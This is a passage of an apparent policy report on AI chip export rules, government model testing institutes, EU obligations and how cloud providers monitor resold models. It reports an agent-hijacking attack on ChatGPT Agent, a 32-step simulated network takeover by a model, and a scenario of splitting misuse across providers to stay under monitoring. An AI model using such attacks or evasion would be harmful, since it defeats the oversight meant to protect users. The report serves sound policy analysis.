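BIS acted before Congress, announcing a rule on remote access to chips in mid-November. It said that data centres in third countries should not become a way around existing controls. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

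Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that rents substantial compute to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea.

BIS measures the compute in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million TPP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second, like those in the earlier worked example, has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is equal to

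12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

This agrees with TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 Nvidia H100s, reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 such chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model in a useful time. Because it counts available capacity rather than training compute, it also covers customers who only run finished models, whom the earlier compute thresholds missed. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

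If a data centre in Japan orders 2,000 H100s, the seller must obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. If the data centre later switches 1,000 of the chips from Japanese customers to a Chinese one, it must get permission from BIS, even though no chip has moved. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes these duties.

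Sellers cannot avoid the rule by deliberately not asking questions. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under BIS's general guidance on knowing one's customers, sellers who see warning signs must investigate. Foreign companies that resell American chips are liable too. BIS can impose civil penalties on them by itself, but criminal cases depend on the Justice Department and often on another country agreeing to extradite the suspect.

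The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group that shares computing work. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres without reaching the limit at any of them, if those data centres had no other restricted customers. This arrangement would suit running many copies of a finished model better than training a large one.

Data centres that were already renting more than the limit to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November) to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is too early to know how many will apply, how many licences BIS will grant or whether it will punish those that ignore the deadline.

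### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

BIS says the October 2023 controls already prohibited renting these chips to Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That would mean some data centres had been breaking the law for three years. The claim is more plausible for a deal like INF Tech's, where someone bought the chips for a known Chinese customer, than for a data centre that rented out spare capacity. It is also hard to reconcile with BIS's years of advice that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and with its support for the Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly be necessary if BIS could already prohibit such rentals.

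WilmerHale raises the same problem with the new rule. If a court decided that BIS was regulating a service rather than the use of exported hardware, it might find that the agency had exceeded its authority. The Senate could remove most of this uncertainty by passing the bill.

Nvidia has already warned its customers that the bill could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action, and indicated that it would not sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, which relayed a CNBC report. Nvidia's limit is much looser than the government's. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,000 to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, but that would be more than five times what the government's limit allows.

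The new rule answers one of the objections from 2021. It applies to anyone holding controlled chips outside the United States, so customers can no longer avoid it just by choosing a foreign provider. They would need one that uses other chips or is willing to break American law.

### Tracking the chips themselves

Rules about renting chips are of little use if nobody knows where the chips are. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme allegedly involved filling a facility with non-working copies of the missing servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to deceive inspectors.

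The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. The method does not work while a chip is in a warehouse or in transit, and it cannot identify who is renting a running chip.

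By early December 2026, Congress had not passed this bill either. Nvidia had long resisted tighter controls, but The Standard reported that the company would require certain foreign cloud providers to use Nvidia's location tracking. This may give lawmakers much of what they want for those providers, though a company policy is easier to change than a law.

### Safety, rivalry and cooperation with other countries

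The purpose of customer checks changed between 2021 and 2026. Order 13984 was meant to catch hackers, and Order 14110 added concern about dangerous AI models. The November 2026 rule is mainly meant to deny computing power to China and other rivals. It could still improve safety somewhat if it prevents a reckless developer from obtaining chips, but it applies to customers according to where they or their parent companies are based. Its remote-access limit would cover a Chinese company renting 1,000 chips for harmless scientific work but not an Indian company renting 100,000 to train a dangerous model.

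American policy towards China is also less uniform than the rule suggests. Under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, American companies can apply to sell some advanced chips to buyers in China. The buyer must screen remote users, and the application must list those with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The US government thus relies on Chinese buyers to check customers for it. Nvidia said in August that its sales to Chinese data centres were close to zero, so the arrangement has had little use.

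The November rule also puts pressure on countries that are not American rivals. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports, which gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The Commerce Department has said it may impose import restrictions, among other measures, on countries that tolerate evasion.

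Some of these governments are already helping. Singapore's police joined American agents in inspecting Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those disclosures could also help with safety by showing where large amounts of compute are, whoever the customer is.

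The EU's compute threshold creates duties for model developers rather than for the cloud providers they rent from, and the UK tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari notes that governments in the United States, the EU and the UK rely on the compute figures that companies report and have no independent technical way to check them.

The record-keeping and location checks could also help verify compliance with the kind of international AI agreement that Avellar and Grunewald have in mind. But China would have to accept methods that the United States first used against Chinese companies, and it would probably want American developers to face the same checks. The November rule does not require this of them, so an agreement would need new rules even if it reused the same technology.

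## 2023 to 2026: government testing institutes, voluntary commitments and the EU code

Governments can use customer checks to learn who is renting large numbers of chips, but finding out what the finished model can do requires testing it. In 2023 neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a law that let officials demand a model before its release. Both governments instead asked developers for access, and most large developers eventually agreed.

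### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased models from theft. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September.

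That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, several developers went further and agreed that governments should help test their next models before release. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to do this work and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States set up a similar institute. The agreement was slow to take effect, and in April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had still not given the British institute access to unreleased models.

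In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. However, each company sets its own limits and faces no penalty for breaking its promises. In December 2025, METR, the non-profit tester, counted twelve companies with a published framework.

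The Seoul text was weaker on government testing. Companies would consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including tests by their home governments and by other bodies those governments approved of. Because most leading developers are American, this wording gave Britain's institute little to rely on if the US government objected.

| Company | Position in the supply chain | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 |
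|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM | Cloud providers and developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Developer with its own data centres | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Developer | No | Yes | Safety chapter only |
| Nvidia | Chip designer and developer | Yes | Joined later | No |
| Samsung Electronics | Chipmaker and developer | No | Yes | No |

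The cloud and chip companies in the table also make AI models, and the commitments cover those models. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text includes a commitment for cloud providers to check their customers or for chipmakers to track their chips. Companies that mainly supply hardware or rent out compute, such as TSMC, CoreWeave and Oracle, signed none of the three documents.

### The agreements behind a test

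A general promise to allow testing leaves open who may see a model, when, and under what conditions. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began to settle these questions in August 2024 through separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute would receive major new models before and after their release.

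The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a developer could refuse to submit its next model without breaking the law. According to MeriTalk, the US institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

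In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reported that the administration later renegotiated the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect its own priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. Meta and Amazon were not among them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

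### What the testers do

CAISI concentrates on whether a model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with some or all of the safeguards removed, because the normal version might refuse to write an attack program and testers would not know whether it could write one. They can test the safeguards separately by trying to bypass them on the normal version.

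The agreements allow CAISI to run tests using classified systems, which it needs when the test questions contain secrets. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The developer sees the findings and can fix problems before release, but the findings stay private unless CAISI or the developer publishes them.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent. The attack worked about half the time and let an outsider control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can make a product safer, though OpenAI chose to publish the story.

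In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, in a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practising attacks. The attack had 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model completed all of them in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had done so even once.

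The model averaged 22 steps over all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The three successful attempts account for 96 of the 220 steps completed, so the other seven averaged about 18. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

The simulated network also had no security staff trying to stop the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore did not claim that the model could break into a well-defended company. The test does provide evidence that the model could carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, which a question-and-answer exam could not have shown.

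### A second American process, run by the NSA

In June 2026 President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up another way for the government to examine models with advanced cyber abilities before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, uses a classified test to decide which models qualify as "covered frontier models".

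Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or hospitals. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for new models. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role through the Secretary of Commerce. A month earlier, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

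The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. Developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Outsiders have had little chance to judge the definition or the length of the review. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework on 3 August without publishing it or the measures it would use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September.

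One reason to keep the test questions secret is that developers can train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on a widely available test, which makes its score a poor measure of its real abilities. This does not justify the government keeping the framework's rules secret too. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggested having government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, so this is a practical way to get outside checks despite the secrecy, though it would take some extra time.

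The government had also shown by then that it could act without a developer's consent. Ten days after the order, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under the national security directive on foreign users. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model might reasonably fear that a worrying result would lead to another directive. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the episode affects companies' willingness to comply.

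### CAISI after the appointments of October 2026

CAISI had three leaders in 2026. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

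In September Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The next month he formed a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work in the field. Its members include the Pentagon's technology chief and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

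The centre still belongs to NIST, but two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a closer link to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Neither side has much evidence yet, because the arrangement is new and the sources are anonymous. The lack of published reports makes the critics' concern more serious, because outsiders would have no earlier findings from the same period to compare with softened findings.

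The centre has continued some technical work under its new name. With the data company Scale AI, it developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with either legitimate or harmful work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and about 67 per cent in the best cases. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. However, a test of chemistry knowledge cannot show whether a novice could make a weapon.

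It is also unclear how the centre's work will fit with private audits. Signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked AP what role was left for government testing if companies hired their own evaluators. One answer is that a private auditor would not normally be able to run the NSA's classified tests.

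### When the developer or its government says no

The main criticism of the institutes is that they can test only what a developer chooses to give them. In spring 2026 AISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview. In September it published a letter explaining that Anthropic had allowed no organisation outside the United States to use a later model, Mythos 5.1. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

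British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to more than the one model, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treated the American block as established. On 12 October, after several weeks of talks with developers and the US government, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not name all of the models.

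AISI responds to the criticism by saying that it has long-standing arrangements with the major developers and speaks to them every day. Narayan similarly said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

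Under the cooperative approach, developers have supplied models without safeguards and fixed the flaws that testers found. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to make the company's engineers helpful. However, goodwill doesn't protect an institute against a developer with something to hide or a foreign government that wants to go first. An institute that relies on goodwill may also hesitate to publish harsh findings about companies whose next models it hopes to test. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

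Narayan promised in the same speech to legislate wherever necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quoted both).

### The European Union's binding route

In 2024 the EU passed a law, the AI Act, that puts duties on any company that supplies a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, to customers in the EU. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

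Most large developers follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives companies an agreed way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply and show it some other way.

The safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American reporting threshold of 2023. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Under the code it must then assess the model's risks, normally with the help of outside evaluators, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The developer does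 not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

If the Commission has doubts, it can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. A company that ignores a binding request or refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

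The Commission has since sent its first binding requests for information, the mildest of its powers and much weaker than forcing an evaluation of a frontier model. Separate rules set out when a developer must notify the EU of a serious incident.

The EU's power to investigate is also limited to models on the EU market, so a developer that keeps a model inside the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, probably doesn't have to give the Commission access to it. AISI faced a similar gap in September. Still, the voluntary institutes can sometimes examine a model months before anyone uses it.

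### Hosting or modifying someone else's model

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM signed the EU code as developers of their own models. When Amazon's cloud service offers a model made by Anthropic, Anthropic remains responsible for the duties on general-purpose models. Similarly, under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, when a developer uploads a model to someone else's hosting site, the developer rather than the site is the model's provider.

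A company that builds another company's model into its own product is entitled to documentation from the developer that covers what the model can and cannot do. It may have separate duties for the product, for example if it uses the model to screen job applicants. It can also take on the developer's duties. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market but the product is sold there, the guidelines treat the company that built the product as the model's provider.

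A company that modifies a model takes on duties only if the change is very large. As a rule of thumb, it becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would be 10²⁵ FLOP, and few companies retrain a model on that scale. It is equivalent to running about 9,600 of the chips in the earlier worked example for 30 days.

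The limit spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but it is a poor measure of danger, because someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model would stay far below it.

### Testing across borders

Institutes in different countries can get different results for the same model because they ask it different questions or give it different tools. To compare their methods, nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator.

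American, British and Singaporean experts ran the first joint test in 2024 on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They compared how each institute measured general knowledge, hallucination and performance in several languages. A second exercise tested two more open-weight models, from Mistral and Google, in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A third, in 2025, tested agents and covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

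The network used open-weight models in its first two exercises, so no member had to ask a developer for special access, but this also meant it was practising on models already in public use. An unreleased model is harder to share because each institute has its own agreement with the developer, and the network cannot make a member pass on what it receives.

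## 2023 to 2026: how a developer and its cloud provider divide safety duties

A frontier developer is usually both a customer of a large cloud provider and a supplier to it. The developer rents chips to train and run its models, and the provider learns little about that work beyond billing and hardware data. The developer also lets the provider resell its models to other businesses through a platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure or Google's Vertex AI. The provider learns much more when it resells a model, because it runs the model and handles every prompt and response.

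Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider in 2019 and built a supercomputer exclusively for it. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The next month OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic, which already rented computing power from Amazon and Google, agreed to buy $30 billion of it from Microsoft. Amazon now sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through its Bedrock service, and Microsoft has built Claude into its own products.

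### A request to Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Suppose a software company sells an assistant for network engineers. The assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.1, which the company buys through Bedrock. One user asks the assistant for a program that breaks into a mail server.

The software company has an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS has the company's email address and payment details, and American law generally does not require AWS to check more than that. The software company may know who the user is, but AWS and Anthropic probably do not.

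The request first passes through the software company's own system. AWS suggests that customers add filters there and watch for suspicious users, but leaves the decision to the customers.

Bedrock then sends the request to a copy of Claude in an account that AWS owns and operates. According to AWS, Anthropic cannot enter that account or see its logs. Anthropic carried out its safety duties earlier, when it trained the model to refuse certain requests and wrote the use policy that customers must follow.

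If the model writes the program anyway, AWS may notice. AWS keeps every Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompt and answer for up to 30 days and scans them with software, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS staff may read whatever the software flags, but AWS does not share the stored text with Anthropic.

When AWS suspects a violation, it can email the software company to ask for an explanation. If the company has broken the terms or does not reply, AWS can suspend the company's access to one model or to all of Bedrock. That would cut off every user of the assistant, and only the software company can easily remove just the user responsible.

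The email is a sensible first step, because the user may have permission to test that mail server. AWS acknowledges that safety filters cannot tell malicious intent from legitimate work, such as a police analyst's review of threats. An AWS employee who reads the prompt has the same difficulty.

### Different rules for different models

A customer can buy an OpenAI model from OpenAI, Microsoft or AWS, and each seller handles customer data differently. OpenAI keeps its own monitoring logs for direct customers. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* set out the Azure rules in 2024, and a January reply on Microsoft Q&A (2026) gave the same default storage period.

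| | OpenAI model bought directly | OpenAI model on Azure | OpenAI model on Bedrock | Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller stores for up to 30 days | Monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers | Prompts and answers | Only what its software flags | All prompts and answers |
| Who looks for misuse | OpenAI | Microsoft's software, and staff for flagged items | AWS's software | AWS's software, and possibly staff for flagged items |
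| Does the developer receive the prompts? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who can avoid storage? | Approved customers | Approved customers | Eligible customers | Members of a special programme, until 31 December 2026 |

The Bedrock column for OpenAI leaves out its open-weight models, which have no such storage rule. AWS has also become much stricter. In an older version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS promised that it stored no prompts and that no employee read them. It now stores all customer data for Fable 5 and sometimes reads it, whereas the 2023 and 2024 proposals for using cloud providers as overseers tried to avoid reading customer data.

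The exemptions weaken this monitoring. Members of AWS's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme can use Fable 5 without any of their data being stored until the end of 2026. After that, AWS will store their data too, though it plans to let them keep it in their own storage under their own encryption keys. On Azure, some customers can opt out of human review, which Microsoft warns may make detection less accurate.

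Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want an exemption, and a large, well-known company is less likely than an anonymous customer to plan an attack. But a thief who breaks into such a company's account also gets its exemption. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes how attackers can take over a customer's account and sell access to the models on Bedrock, leaving the customer with the bill. A stricter identity check when the account was opened would not prevent this.

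### Misuse spread across several sellers

A criminal group could divide one attack among three services. It could write deceptive emails with a model it buys directly from OpenAI, sort a stolen staff directory with an OpenAI model on Azure, and look for flaws in the victim's software with Claude on Bedrock. Each request could plausibly come from an ordinary marketing, personnel or security department.

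OpenAI can read the requests about emails, Microsoft can read those about the directory, and AWS can read those about the flaws. If the group divides its requests equally, OpenAI has the text of only a third of them, although it made two of the three models, and Anthropic has the text of none.

The 30-day limit makes the pattern harder still to find. If the group spreads its work evenly over 90 days, each seller stores at most a third of its own share at any time. This amounts to

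1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

of all the requests, unless an early warning leads a seller to keep more.

AWS could give developers some warning of misuse without handing over prompts. Its older terms allowed it to send them statistics from its classifiers, but the current terms no longer mention this. Anthropic might learn from such statistics that requests for hacking tools were rising on Bedrock, but it would not see the wording that got past Claude's safeguards, which it would need to retrain the model.

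Developers and cloud providers can voluntarily investigate together. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly disclosed that hackers working for several governments had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it published such findings to help others protect themselves. The two companies had unusually close ties, so their cooperation is weak evidence that competing sellers would do the same.

### Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board

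The best-documented safety arrangement between a developer and its cloud provider is the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI (2023) described shortly before the Bletchley summit. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft was supposed to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold without the board's approval. According to Microsoft's account in Futurum Group's *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a model that crossed the threshold had to be reviewed before it was first released or used in other products. The board did not decide whether to train a model.

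GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed the tests. Microsoft confirmed this in 2024 and said the board had approved the tests afterwards. In this case the cloud provider moved ahead of the safety review, whereas proposals for cloud oversight tend to assume that the provider will restrain the developer.

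Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board of directors in July 2024. That September, OpenAI gave an independent committee of its directors oversight of safety and the power to delay releases (OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*). It is unclear whether the two companies' joint board still reviews models, or what became of it under their new contract of October 2025.

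OpenAI's review board with Microsoft may still meet, but Microsoft is no longer the only cloud provider reselling OpenAI's models. In 2023 OpenAI gave copies of its strongest models only to Microsoft. Developers that offer models through Amazon's Bedrock service usually deliver a copy to AWS as well, which gives thieves another company to target. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have a similar review board with AWS.

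### Investment, cloud spending and revenue shares

The FTC staff's January 2025 report uses the term "circular spending" for developers spending much of their investors' money on computing from those same investors. The table lists the publicly reported investments alongside the spending each developer promised.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
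| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the second $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Google could expect more in sales than it had invested, before the cost of chips and electricity. The providers could also limit their losses if a partner could not pay. One noted in an internal document that it could then rent the machines to someone else or use them itself.

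Each partnership also reportedly gives the provider a share of the developer's revenue, including from customers who buy directly from the developer. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was reportedly capped at $92 billion.

The investments bring less formal control than their size suggests. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Some agreements gave the provider a right to be consulted on important decisions or notified of them in advance, and one provider looked at its partner's revenue trends every week. These rights might let a provider raise a safety concern early, but they do not let it block a release.

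Commercial terms can also make a cautious release harder. The staff found that at least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. A developer might want to release a risky model on its own service first, because it can read the prompts there and respond quickly to misuse. Under such a clause, it would have to sell the model from the first day on a platform where it cannot read prompts.

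### Whether a provider would discipline a developer it partly owns

Suppose a provider learns that a developer is training a model in breach of the developer's own safety framework. Suspending the developer would hurt the provider's revenue and investment, while the harm this would prevent is uncertain and would mostly fall on other people. The developer might also continue the work at another provider. The FTC staff found that contracts and technical differences make switching costly, but OpenAI and Anthropic now rent computing power from several providers.

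The contrary argument is that a cloud provider with a large investment in a developer has more to lose from a disaster than one that only rents out chips. A provider that resells the developer's models would also have to answer to its own customers. It has better information than an outsider, and its threat to suspend the developer is believable because it can rent the chips to someone else.

Illustrative numbers help to show how far this second argument goes. Suppose the provider's stake is worth $60 billion, suspending the developer would reduce it by $6 billion, and failing to suspend it might lead to an incident that halves the stake, a loss of $30 billion. A provider that cared only about its stake would suspend the developer if the chance of the incident were above

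6 ÷ 30 = 20 per cent.

If the incident would wipe out the whole stake, the required chance falls to 10 per cent. It cannot fall further, however many people the incident would hurt, because an investor cannot lose more than its stake. Financial exposure therefore gives a provider good reason to prevent likely, expensive failures but much less reason to prevent a catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance. Legal liability for harm to others, or the loss of customers in the rest of its business, would give the provider more reason to prevent such a catastrophe.

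The conflict of interest is much weaker when the provider deals with a customer who misuses a resold model. A single Bedrock customer usually contributes little revenue, so AWS loses little by suspending it. Both arguments are largely untested for frontier developers, the most important case, because no cloud provider is publicly known to have suspended one over safety.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

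In early 2026 the US government tried to use these business relationships against Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude partly through products from Microsoft and other contractors. Anthropic wanted the department to agree not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted that it must decide what its AI tools could safely do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

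On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor could do business with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so the ban, taken literally, would have forced them to stop both selling Claude and renting chips to Anthropic. The government could have crippled a frontier developer this way without any law on AI.

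The formal notice that followed was narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the department. Google and Amazon took the same position for non-defence work (*Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026)), and Amazon said it was helping defence customers move to other models. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* noted that all three cloud companies had answered through spokespeople and published no statements of their own.

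Microsoft (2026) soon went further, asking the judge in a court brief of 10 March to suspend the designation for existing contracts. It pointed out that the department had allowed itself six months to stop using Claude but had given contractors no time. Microsoft would have to find every defence product that contained Claude, rebuild it and confirm that it still met the contract. Microsoft also said that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or put machines in a position to start a war by themselves.

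Microsoft had a commercial interest in the outcome because it sold Claude and had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. This is some evidence that a provider with a financial stake in a developer will defend it, even against a very large customer, but it doesn't show what the provider would do if the developer were behaving dangerously.

The courts reached different conclusions because the department had relied on two laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the department had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026). The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim".

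But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, while the law in the California case refers to an "adversary" (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic's training could limit what the department did with Claude, even without malicious intent.

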